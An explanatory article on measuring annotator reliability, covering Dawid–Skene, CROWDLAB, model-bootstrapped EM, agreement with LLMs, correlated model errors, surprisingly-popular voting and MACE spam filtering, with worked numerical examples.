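The annotators don't have to be people, and Whitehill and colleagues say that some can be automatic classifiers. The simplest way to use a model is to treat it as one more annotator who labeled every item. Dawid–Skene or GLAD then estimates the model's error rates along with everyone else's, so a poor model should get little weight.

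The method uses only the model's chosen label, so a 51% guess counts as much as a 99% one. Dawid–Skene also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently given the true label. A classifier trained on the majority's labels will tend to repeat the majority's mistakes, and the method then counts the repetition as new evidence. Using several LLMs doesn't avoid the problem because, as *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes, they share training data and violate the same assumption.

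Goh and colleagues tried this approach when they tested CROWDLAB. They wrote that adding the model improved Dawid–Skene, but in their table, adding the weaker of two image classifiers made Dawid–Skene considerably worse at picking out wrong consensus labels.

### Estimating error rates from a trained classifier

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, give the model a much bigger role. They wanted a method that works when each item has only one label, where ordinary EM rates everybody as perfect. Their solution, model-bootstrapped EM, puts the model's predictions in the place of the true labels:

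1. Train a classifier on the annotators' labels, using the majority vote where an item has several.
2. Have the classifier predict a label for every item.
3. Compute each annotator's error rates as if the predictions were the truth.
4. Use the error rates to work out how likely each possible label is for each item, and retrain the classifier with those probabilities as weights.

Two rounds were enough in their experiments. Step 3 is a matter of counting:

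$$\hat{\pi}_{ks} = \frac{\text{items the model put in class } k \text{ and the annotator labelled } s}{\text{the annotator's items that the model put in class } k}$$

If the model classifies 40 of an annotator's comments as hateful and the annotator marked 30 of those as hateful, the annotator's estimated recognition rate for hateful comments is 75%. The other 25% counts as the annotator's error, even if the model was wrong about all ten comments. The "error rate" is therefore the annotator's rate of disagreement with the model, calculated separately for each class.

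This should catch spam. Suppose some annotators are always right and others click at random. Random labels are unrelated to the items' content, so the classifier learns mostly from the accurate annotators and agrees with them more often. But if the classifier memorizes its training labels, it will agree with everybody, and the method will again rate all annotators as perfect.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that each round uses fresh items, but the algorithm predicts the same items it trained on. The model behind the method also assumes that some classifier of the chosen type could get every item right, and that an annotator's chance of error depends only on an item's true class. Sarcastic comments could easily break both of the model's assumptions.

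Khetan and colleagues used their method to argue for labelling many items once rather than fewer items several times. They calculated that, for yes-or-no labels with equally common classes and identical annotators, this produces a better classifier on a fixed budget when annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. But the buyer can then no longer compare different annotators' labels for the same item, so the model is the only check on most labels.

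The method did best with simulated annotators. With one label per image, it nearly matched a version given the true error rates. On real labels from the image dataset MS-COCO, the resulting classifier reached an F1 of 0.451, compared with 0.447 for ordinary EM, 0.433 for majority vote and 0.512 for training on the final, cleaned labels. These figures measure the classifier, but the researchers don't report how accurate the estimated error rates were for the real annotators, which is what matters to an annotator whose pay depends on them.

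Later methods train a neural network and the annotators' confusion matrices together, as *crowd-hpo* (2025) describes in its overview of the field.

### How CROWDLAB weighs the votes

CROWDLAB needs no repeated rounds. It takes a weighted average of a classifier's probabilities and the annotators' labels, giving more weight to the sources that seem more reliable. The weights are

$$w_j = 1 - \frac{1 - s_j}{1 - A_{\text{MLC}}} \qquad\qquad w_M = \left(1 - \frac{1 - A_M}{1 - A_{\text{MLC}}}\right)\sqrt{\bar{n}}$$

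$s_j$ is the rate at which annotator $j$ agrees with other annotators on shared items. $A_M$ is the rate at which the classifier agrees with the majority vote on items with more than one label. $A_{\text{MLC}}$ is the agreement rate from always choosing the most common label, and $\bar{n}$ is the average number of labels per item. An annotator who does no better than always choosing the most common label gets a weight of 0, and one who always agrees with the others gets a weight of 1.

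With two equally common classes, $A_{\text{MLC}}$ is 0.5. An annotator who agrees with the others 85% of the time gets a weight of 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. If the classifier matches the majority vote about 83% of the time and items have 1.44 labels on average, its weight is about 0.8. The classifier gets a higher weight despite its lower agreement rate because of the square root.

The formulas also score annotators by their agreement with each other, but the classifier by its agreement with the majority vote. Suppose three annotators label every item, and they and the classifier are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two annotators then agree on 82% of items, but the classifier agrees with the majority vote on 88%, because the majority is right more often than any single annotator. Each annotator gets a weight of 0.64 and the classifier gets 1.31, about twice as much, even though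 they are equally accurate.

The combined probability that an item belongs to class $k$ is

$$\hat{p}(k) = \frac{w_M\,\hat{p}_M(k) + \sum_j w_j\,\hat{p}_j(k)}{w_M + \sum_j w_j}$$

where $\hat{p}_M(k)$ is the classifier's probability and the sum covers the annotators who labelled the item. Each annotator's label counts as a probability of $P$ for the chosen class, with the rest shared equally among the other classes. $P$ is the average agreement with the consensus and is the same for everyone.

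Now take an item with two possible classes, A and B, that only one annotator has labelled. The annotator says A, and the classifier gives A a probability of 0.1. With $P$ at 0.9 and the weights from above, the combined probability of A is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9}{0.8 + 0.7} = \frac{0.08 + 0.63}{1.5} = 0.47$$

The consensus label is B because the classifier's prediction outweighs the label A from the item's only annotator. This happens whenever the classifier gives A a probability below 0.15. If a second annotator with the same weight also chose A, its consensus probability would rise to 0.61 and A would become the consensus label.

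The result depends on both the evidence and the method of combining it. Goh and colleagues also tested a version that applies Bayes' rule, with the classifier's probabilities as the prior. If the classifier gives the annotator's label a 10% probability and the annotator is right 90% of the time on both classes, Bayes' rule compares 0.1 × 0.9 with 0.9 × 0.1 and gives the label a 50% probability.

### From consensus to annotator score

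CROWDLAB scores each annotator with a weighted average of two numbers:

$$a = \bar{w}\,Q + (1 - \bar{w})\,A$$

$A$ is the share of the annotator's labels that match the consensus, counting only items with more than one label. $Q$ is the average combined probability of the annotator's labels across all their items. The label in the example above doesn't affect $A$, because nobody else labelled the item, but it counts as 0.47 in $Q$. The weight $\bar{w}$ is $w_M/(w_M + w_0)$, where $w_0$ is the average annotator weight times the average number of labels per item. With the numbers used so far, $w_0$ is about 1.01 and $\bar{w}$ is 0.44.

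Goh and colleagues include $Q$ because they argue that when two annotators disagree with the consensus equally often, the one whose disagreeing labels the classifier considers more likely should score higher. Suppose both match the consensus on 90 of 100 shared items, and the classifier gives those 90 labels an average probability of 0.9. It gives each of the first annotator's other ten labels a probability of 0.4, and each of the second's 0.1. Their $Q$ values are 0.85 and 0.82, and their final scores are 0.878 and 0.865.

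This makes sense for ordinary mistakes. Calling a cat a dog is more forgivable than calling it a truck, and a decent classifier will give "dog" the higher probability. But if the second annotator was right on those ten items and the classifier was confidently wrong, the formula penalizes the annotator more than it would if the classifier had been wrong but less confident. The gap in this example is small, but the second annotator would still rank lower by score.

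Cleanlab's published code gives the model further influence. It uses the model to break ties in the majority vote, so if two annotators disagree, the one who agrees with the model is automatically counted as correct. By default, the program then computes a new consensus that includes the model's vote and measures the model's accuracy again, against labels that the model helped to choose. The table of annotators also has a column for agreement with the consensus, which does count items with a single label. In the example above, the annotator would be recorded as disagreeing with a consensus to which no other annotator contributed.

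### CROWDLAB's tests against older methods

Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB in 2022 on 10,000 small photographs with ten possible labels. For the main test, they deliberately built a poor dataset from the labels of 511 annotators, starting with the least accurate and adding better ones until every photograph had at least one label. The annotators were right 90.9% of the time on average. They trained two classifiers on the majority-vote labels. ResNet-18 was right 87.9% of the time and the Swin Transformer 94.0%. A second dataset had about 50 labels per photograph.

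One test was to rank the consensus labels from least to most trustworthy and check how many of the lowest were wrong. The table shows the "lift" for the lowest 100, which is their error rate divided by the error rate of labels picked at random.

| Method | Few labels, ResNet-18 | Few labels, Swin | About 50 labels each, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 13.3 | 14.6 | 39.7 |
| Dawid–Skene with the model as an annotator | 8.6 | 12.5 | 37.3 |
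| GLAD | 15.9 | 15.9 | 47.4 |
| Classifier alone | 19.2 | 21.9 | 21.1 |
| CROWDLAB | 17.8 | 20.9 | 48.7 |

CROWDLAB beats Dawid–Skene and GLAD in all three columns, but its lead on the sparse data is smaller than it looks. Lift is the share of wrong labels among those ranked lowest, divided by the overall error rate. Since the number of wrong labels must be a whole number, the published figures imply an overall error rate of about 4.0% for CROWDLAB with Swin and about 5.5% for the other two, even though the researchers meant to score all methods on the same labels. Converting lift back to counts gives 83 wrong labels among the 100 that CROWDLAB ranked lowest, compared with 87 for GLAD and 79 for Dawid–Skene. With 50 labels per photograph, GLAD was also ahead on the lowest ten, with a lift of 89.7 to CROWDLAB's 65.8.

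On the sparse data, the classifier alone did slightly better than CROWDLAB at this cutoff, though not on the lowest 500 labels. Goh and colleagues also tried giving all annotators the same weight and found that this made surprisingly little difference. A method can therefore produce good consensus labels with little information about which annotators are good, so accurate consensus labels are weak evidence that the annotator scores are accurate.

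The researchers tested the scores directly by checking whether they ranked annotators in order of true accuracy, and they report that CROWDLAB did best overall. *Utilizing supervised models to infer consensus labels and their quality*, an earlier version of the paper by Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, plots the rank correlations for the sparse dataset on an axis from 0.50 to 0.75. Correlations in that range are useful for deciding whose work to check first, but they leave many annotators ranked in the wrong place, even on photographs of things like cats and trucks, where nearly every image has a right answer.

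### Training on the majority and grading the minority

Methods that train a classifier on the majority's labels and then use it to grade annotators are circular. Suppose three annotators label thousands of comments, and 20% of the comments quote an insult to criticize it. Two of the annotators mark these as hateful because they contain the insult. The third reads them properly and marks them as harmless. The majority vote is wrong on all of them, and the classifier learns that comments with insults are hateful. If the three agree on everything else and the classifier learns the majority's rule perfectly, the two careless annotators match it on 100% of the comments and the careful one on 80%.

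Dawid–Skene would make the same mistake without a classifier, because two annotators who always agree look reliable. The classifier makes the mistake worse by adding what looks like an independent vote for the majority's view, and by applying that view to comments that only the third annotator labelled.

CROWDLAB uses held-out predictions because the classifier could otherwise memorize the label from an item's only annotator and repeat it, making that annotator look right every time. Each copy of the classifier trains on four fifths of the data and predicts labels only for the remaining fifth. This also handles random mistakes well, because they don't form a pattern that the classifier could learn from other items.

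The classifier can learn a misreading that many annotators share. The copy that scores the label on one quoted insult was trained on hundreds of others, most of them labelled hateful, so it predicts "hateful" with high confidence. The data is also split by item rather than by annotator, so someone who labelled a third of it is scored by copies of the classifier that have learned their habits, while a newcomer has had almost no influence on any copy. A buyer could fix this by excluding all of an annotator's labels from training before scoring that person, but the misreading would remain in everybody else's labels.

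Writing about diagnostic tests, Walter and Irwig warn that treating one source, such as a senior clinician, as free of error biases the estimated error rates of all the others. If a yes-or-no reference is wrong on 10% of items, a perfect annotator scores 90%, and an annotator who makes exactly the same mistakes as the reference scores 100%.

Breaking this circularity requires labels from outside the calculation. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, runs Dawid–Skene with a trusted subset of items that each had five independent annotations. The researchers keep the labels of these items fixed throughout the calculation and use them to set each annotator's initial error rates. In the example above, even a few dozen correctly labelled quotations would show that the third annotator was the reliable one on such comments. But the trusted subset has to include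 the kind of item that the majority gets wrong, or the majority will still appear reliable.

### Using a language model to estimate reliability

An LLM prompted only with the instructions has not been trained on the annotators' labels, so it avoids this particular circularity. In their car-advert study, Ventirozos and colleagues used an LLM in the most direct way, as an answer key for the annotators.

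*ARTICLE* (Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, 2025) scores annotators by how well an LLM can predict their labels, rather than by whether its own labels match theirs. The aim is to keep annotators with unusual but consistent opinions about what is offensive. The researchers give Mistral-7B ten of a person's labelled comments and have it predict that person's labels on the rest. If the F1 of these predictions falls below a threshold, they consider the annotator inconsistent and remove all of that person's labels.

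In principle, this is an improvement for dissenters. Someone who finds all swearing harmless would score badly when compared with the majority, but could pass this test if ten examples are enough for the model to learn the rule. Someone with a subtler rule might not pass, and the researchers acknowledge that the method can't reliably separate justified disagreement from inconsistency. The test might also pass an annotator who always clicks the same button, because their answers are very easy to predict. Whether it does depends on how the F1 treats a label that never occurs.

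The tests used two collections of online comments. At a threshold of 0.45, the method kept about 70% of the annotators in the first and only about 55% in the second. In the first collection, the same five people labelled each set of 20 comments. With the ten examples set aside, a person's F1 may be based on only ten predictions, which is very little evidence for discarding their work.

Dutta and colleagues then used Mistral to predict the combined labels of the remaining Democrats, Republicans and independents. For Democrats, its F1 was 0.70 on the first collection and 0.62 on the second. When they instead selected annotators with CrowdTruth, which scores people by their agreement with other annotators, F1 was 0.67 and 0.45. But they had kept the first set of annotators because Mistral could predict their labels, so it isn't surprising that it could also predict their combined labels, and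 the result doesn't show that these people had worked more carefully.

A better sign is that different LLMs flagged many of the same people. Each model flagged the half of the annotators it predicted worst. Of the people flagged by either of two models, 60% to 68% were flagged by both, compared with about 33% for two random halves. The flags do seem to reflect something about the annotators, though it could partly be a type of opinion that all of these models predict poorly.

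Some of the published examples also have more than one explanation. One annotator marked a friendly comment about former students as offensive and a comment with a racial slur as not offensive, and two others show the same pattern. These annotators may have been clicking at random, or they may have read the scale backwards, in which case their labels would count as highly informative under Raykar and Yu's score.

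Other researchers have returned to Dawid–Skene, with LLMs as the annotators. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this when models agree poorly with each other (kappa below 0.4) or when one seems consistently biased. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to just two LLMs that classified code comments.

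Two annotators are too few for the method to work on its own. With a yes-or-no question, two sets of labels yield only three independent numbers, such as how often both say "yes", how often only the first does and how often only the second does. Dawid–Skene has to estimate five numbers, which are two error rates for each annotator and the true share of "yes" answers. Many combinations of error rates therefore fit the data equally well, including some in which the better model looks like the worse one. The GitHub study started the calculation from 400 human-labelled comments and assumed that both models are usually right, and its reliability estimates depend heavily on those two choices. If a buyer compared a single annotator with a single LLM and had no other labels, the estimates would also depend heavily on the starting values and assumptions.

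## When the question has a right answer: does agreement with the model measure accuracy?

If every item has one right answer, a model-agreement score ranks annotators by accuracy as long as the model is right more than half the time and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The first condition is usually easy to meet, but the second often fails.

### When the ranking is right

Suppose the question is yes-or-no, the model is right on a share $a$ of the items, and the annotator is right on a share $q$. They agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the agreement rate is

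$$A = aq + (1-a)(1-q) = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,q$$

The second form shows that $A$ rises with $q$ whenever $a$ is above 1/2, so even a mediocre model ranks annotators correctly. A better model spreads their scores further apart. If one annotator is right on 95% of items and another on 85%, their scores differ by 8 points when the model is 90% accurate, but by only 2 points when it is 60% accurate.

Without the assumption of independence, the formula needs one more quantity, the share $e$ of items that both get wrong:

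$$A = a + q - 1 + 2e$$

An annotator can therefore score higher by being right more often or by making the same mistakes as the model. The table shows three annotators scored against a model that is 90% accurate.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Items both get wrong | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes independently of the model | 95% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Repeats all the model's mistakes and adds 5% of their own | 85% | 10% | 95% |
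| Copies the model | 90% | 10% | 100% |

The most accurate annotator comes last. Partial imitation of the model is enough to produce this result. An annotator who is 90% accurate scores higher than the first annotator in the table by sharing just over 30% of the model's mistakes, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

An annotator's agreement score can differ from their true accuracy by at most the model's error rate. On items the model gets right, an annotator is right exactly when they agree with it, so only the model's mistakes can create a difference. If someone agrees with a 90% accurate model on 86% of items, their true accuracy is between 76% and 96%. With a 98% accurate model, the range would be 84% to 88%.

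The relevant accuracy is the model's accuracy on the items the annotator labelled, and a high average can hide low accuracy on one kind of item. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) handles this by giving an LLM judge separate false positive and false negative rates, which can vary between groups of items. Suppose 10% of comments are hateful, and a model recognizes 99% of the harmless ones but only 40% of the hateful ones. Its overall accuracy is 93%. On the hateful comments, an annotator who recognizes 90% agrees with the model 42% of the time, and one who recognizes 30% agrees 54% of the time. If the two annotators do equally well on harmless comments, the worse one gets the higher score, even though neither has copied the model's labels. For agreement to rank annotators correctly, the model has to be right more than half the time on each kind of item where they differ.

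### How often mistakes coincide

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on multiple-choice questions and found that they often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more errors in common. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had three models forecast 568 events and found that the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for two human forecasters.

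Polling more models therefore adds less protection than the number of votes suggests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote often overruled a correct minority.

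This also means that an annotator who pastes items into a different chatbot from the buyer's will probably still make many of the same mistakes as the buyer's model. The buyer would have to measure separately, on items with trusted answers, how often an unaided person makes the same mistakes as a model.

### Who is right when they disagree

When an annotator and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The annotator is right in more than half of these disagreements if and only if the annotator is more accurate than the model across all the questions they both answered. This holds however much their mistakes overlap, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison.

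Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested whether the model or the original label is right when the two disagree. They took 640 items from four datasets about factual consistency, where the question is whether a short text is faithful to its source. They labelled every item with an ensemble of GPT-4 and PaLM 2, running each model with four prompts and averaging the probabilities. Two of the researchers then relabelled the items on which the ensemble contradicted the original label. They first worked separately, without seeing either earlier label, and then discussed the items on which they differed.

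The ensemble had contradicted 182 of the 640 labels. By the published percentages, the experts found 84 of those labels (46%) wrong and the other 98 right. For example, the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" had been wrongly labeled inconsistent with a source that calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016. The share of contradicted labels that were wrong varied a lot by task. In the dialogue dataset 34 of 55 were wrong, but in the paraphrasing dataset only 10 of 36 were.

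The original labels were judged correct in slightly more of the disagreements than the ensemble's were. If the labels that nobody contradicted were all correct, the original labels were 87% accurate and the ensemble 85%. An annotator who had produced all the original labels would have had a model-agreement score of only 72%.

The model's confidence helps a good deal in identifying wrong labels. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident in a different label, over two-thirds of the original labels were wrong, but the original annotator was still right in up to a third of these cases.

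The case for trusting the model is much stronger when the annotators are casual crowd workers. Nahum and colleagues recruited some on Mechanical Turk with only basic entry requirements. They rejected 49% of the submissions, often for meaningless or copied explanations. The workers they kept still agreed with each other barely more than chance, with a kappa of 0.07. They also used the SummEval summaries, which crowd workers and experts had already scored. Scores from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.57 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.04 for the crowd workers' scores. When the models and the crowd clearly disagreed, the models were usually closer to the experts, even at low confidence.

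How often a model is right when it disagrees with another grader depends as much on the other grader as on the model. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), GPT-5 mini and a simple text-comparison program both checked answers to medical questions against an answer key. A researcher examined 150 of their disagreements and sided with GPT-5 mini in 91.3%, but the program couldn't recognize synonyms.

All of these checks can miss errors that the model and the human share. Nahum and colleagues' experts never looked at the 458 items on which the ensemble and the original label agreed, so any mistake that both made counts as a correct answer. Both accuracy figures are therefore probably a little too high. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found the same practice in some studies of eye images with a single human grader, which sent only the disagreements between the grader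 and the AI to adjudication. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, reviewers reopened a human decision about including a paper only if all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 contradicted it. They changed five decisions, but an error that even one run repeated would have stayed in the data.

### How accurate current models are

GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are old models, and current ones are much more reliable on easy material. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. If an annotation job were like this exam, agreement with one of those models would be within 2 to 4 points of an annotator's true accuracy, close enough to identify anyone doing seriously bad work.

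The same five models averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Mistakes that a model makes only some of the time do little harm to annotator rankings, because they lower everyone's agreement by about the same amount. A mistake that the model makes every time is worse, because it lowers the scores of only the annotators who get the item right.

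Many of a model's persistent mistakes go in one direction. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 1,200 responses meant for patients and agreed with a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of them. In 102 of the roughly 114 mismatches, the model marked a response as ambiguous when the panel accepted it as accurate. An annotator who is too strict in the same way would share these mistakes and could outscore a colleague who agrees with the radiologists.

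A buyer also has to measure the model's accuracy against labels that may themselves be poor. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had two radiologists check 120 images from each of two widely used collections of chest X-rays. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. A model that had learned to reproduce those labels would look accurate to its developers but often contradict either radiologist. The radiologists didn't always agree with each other, though. In most of those cases, one accepted the label and the other saw no disease or couldn't make it out, so some of the images may not show enough to settle the label.

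Weak labels can also make people who follow a model look more accurate. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants assessed 50 X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without AI help. Their accuracy against the dataset's original labels was 60.4% without help and 65.3% with it. But independent radiologists later graded 23 of the images as borderline, and almost three-quarters of the improvement came from those images.

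### When specialists overturn a majority

Eye medicine provides an early and detailed example of majorities being wrong. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) asked three retina specialists to grade photographs for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale. The specialists first graded alone, then discussed every image on which they differed until all three agreed.

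The discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 of 1,813 images, and made it more severe on 97 of them. The majority had missed 25 of the 210 eyes with moderate or worse disease (11.9%). These numbers don't show that a lone specialist was usually right, since many other dissenters may have accepted the majority's grade.

A specialist who reports disease against two colleagues appears more likely to be right than one who reports none, but a plain agreement score deducts the same amount for both. Each specialist alone caught 74% to 82% of the moderate-or-worse cases and wrongly reported such disease in fewer than 1% of the other eyes. Suppose three specialists each catch 75% of cases, raise false alarms 1% of the time and make their errors independently. With disease as common as it was in these images, a specialist who reports it against two colleagues is right about 39% of the time, while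 one who reports no disease against two colleagues is right about 0.5% of the time.

The researchers also compared the majority grade of three ophthalmologists, eye doctors who were not retina specialists, with the specialists' consensus on the same images. The two differed on 193 images. A specialist attributed 69 of these differences to missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 39 involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens, that can look like disease. Because the same dust appears in many photographs, a grader who doesn't recognize it can make the same mistake repeatedly.

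Krause and colleagues' model differed from the specialists' consensus on 257 images, and it graded 238 of them too severely. This was partly deliberate, because they had tuned it to miss as little disease as possible. That suits a screening tool but would make the model a bad reference for scoring graders. A grader who recognized every healthy eye would have disagreed with the model on 122 of 1,478 healthy images.

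A correct minority won't reliably win over the majority through discussion alone. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021), which studies how groups make yes-or-no decisions after exchanging views, concludes that a minority seldom overturns a majority. The retina specialists had some advantages because they had to continue until everyone agreed, and because a dissenter could point to a spot on the photograph. Adjudicators can also be wrong. Because experts sometimes disagree, *Beyond Majority Vote* had two adjudicators examine some of the same medical passages.

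### Answers that are more popular than expected

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to identify, without an expert, some cases where the minority is right. One example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it as a large, historic city in the state, but a minority know that the capital is Harrisburg.

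In this method, people give their own answer and estimate the share of others who will answer yes. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which the researchers call the "surprisingly popular" answer. In their mathematical version of the example, 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67% would say yes if it weren't. People know both percentages but don't know which situation they are in. Yes voters think the first situation is more likely and predict 86% yes votes on average, while no voters predict 71%. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, 67% vote yes, compared with an average prediction of 81%. "No" gets 33% of the votes instead of the predicted 19%, so the method selects it.

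Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues constructed a second question with the same votes and confidence levels but the opposite right answer, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. In their survey, people who gave opposite answers to the Philadelphia question were about equally confident.

Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The questions included state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks, and whether dermatologists judged skin lesions correctly as benign or malignant. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted close votes, which left the method little room to overturn a majority. For an artwork worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly saying it was worth more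 than $30,000, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. The majority did worse because the professionals all knew that expensive art is rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once per person.

The researchers proved that the method selects the answer best supported by the available evidence, but only for ideal respondents and a large crowd. That answer can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the idea to ranking several options.

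The method needs many people to answer each question, so it can't help with an item that only one or two annotators labelled. The second question might still be useful by itself. People who said no about Philadelphia expected to be outvoted, whereas somebody who clicks the wrong button by accident presumably doesn't. A buyer could ask annotators what they think most others will choose, and treat a low score differently if the annotator expected the disagreements. Prelec and colleagues didn't test this use.

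### When a lone expert is the better bet

Experts can still be more accurate than the model on some kinds of items, such as medical images that take special training to read, and there an expert's answer is the better one to rely on. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, three anaesthesiologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 77% to 92%, while five AI configurations reached 45% to 67%. Grok put 108 of 115 cases in one category and GPT-5.5 put only 14 there, so an annotator's agreement score would have depended mostly on which model the buyer picked.

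The experts had an advantage in that comparison because a senior colleague saw their labels before setting the reference answers. The same problem affects the study's finding that, in the 45 cases where one expert disagreed with the other two, the senior colleague always sided with the two. Still, it would be consistent to trust a lone expert over the model on these images but not over two equally qualified colleagues.

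Ordinary pictures can also be hard for models. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' exam, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. If a careful annotator and a model give different counts, the annotator may well be right, even though the counting takes no expertise.

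In text annotation, a lone annotator deserves more trust after reporting something specific that others could have overlooked. When Nahum and colleagues' two experts discussed their disagreements, 69% of the labels they changed went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had found a contradiction that the other had missed. Agreement among people who found nothing is weaker evidence. Of the items that three crowd workers all called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original labels and the experts.

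An annotator's disagreement with the model is also more credible if the model is known to be biased toward the answer it gave, as when a radiologist accepts a response that an overly strict model judge marked as ambiguous. The same is true if the question has a tempting wrong answer and the annotator knows the subject, as when a lawyer answers a question about Colombian law.

The model is more likely to be right than the annotator when the annotator has no special knowledge, all the evidence is in a short text, and several models give the same answer with high confidence. Even then, some annotators who disagree with the model will be right, as Atasoy and colleagues' adjudication showed.

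## When the question has no single right answer: spam, error and legitimate disagreement

Two people can read the same comment carefully and still disagree about whether it is offensive. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives the example "You're a f—ing legend", which offends people who object to swearing and is a compliment to others. Another of its examples, "I'd almost forgotten that one. What a gem!", could be sincere or sarcastic, and the text doesn't show which.

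People's backgrounds also affect their answers. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. How much people disagree depends on the item. Across eight countries, people differed widely about sexually explicit language, but in every country they considered support for mass murder very harmful.

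Helpfulness and style are no easier to judge. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had annotators assess possible next lines in a conversation. In pilot studies, annotators could say whether a reply was reasonable but struggled to rank reasonable replies consistently, so the researchers dropped the ranking. Collecting preference data often requires this kind of ranking.

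On such items, the formulas that link agreement to accuracy don't help, because there is no single right answer from which to measure accuracy.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of annotation task. A prescriptive task tells annotators to apply a rule from the guidelines, whatever they think of it. A descriptive task asks for the annotator's own view, much like a survey. Many buyers never say which they want, and the resulting labels neither follow one rule nor represent a range of opinions.

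The researchers showed the difference by randomly splitting 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

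Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators, as Cohen's kappa does for two. A buyer who required 80% agreement would pass the typical annotator given detailed guidelines and fail the typical annotator asked for an opinion, even if both were equally careful.

The annotators with the short definition agreed with each other no more than those giving their personal opinions. A buyer may therefore think that annotators are applying a rule when they are mostly using their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues argue that agreement in a descriptive task can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well anyone did it.

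### How three spam filters work

Descriptive tasks still attract spam, so buyers need a way to remove it. *Balancing Quality and Variation* tests three common filters on two datasets with known spammers. The first, DICES-350, covers the safety of conversational AI. Its 123 annotators, 19 of them spammers, each labelled the same 350 items on a three-point scale. The second is a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale. Of the 22 datasets the researchers considered, only these two still had the spammers' answers and enough labels per item.

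One filter is the average Cohen's kappa between an annotator and each of the others. Another is MACE, which Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. It assumes that on each item an annotator either gives the true label or spams. If $t$ is the true label, the probability that the annotator gives label $a$ is

$$P(a \mid t) = \theta\,\mathbf{1}[a=t] + (1-\theta)\,\xi_a$$

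Here $\theta$ is the annotator's competence, the share of items on which they don't spam, and $\xi_a$ is how often they pick label $a$ when they spam. The term $\mathbf{1}[a=t]$ is 1 if $a$ is the true label $t$ and 0 otherwise. An annotator with a competence of 0.8 who picks evenly between two labels when spamming is right on 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of items. Like Dawid–Skene, MACE estimates the true labels and each annotator's competence together.

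The method works well when there is a right answer. On three language tasks with expert answers, competence estimates from the best version of MACE correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with annotators' true accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for plain agreement with other annotators. But under MACE's formula, a label can differ from the "true" one only when the annotator is spamming. If someone sincerely disagrees with the estimated truth on 30% of items, their competence score can be at most about 0.7.

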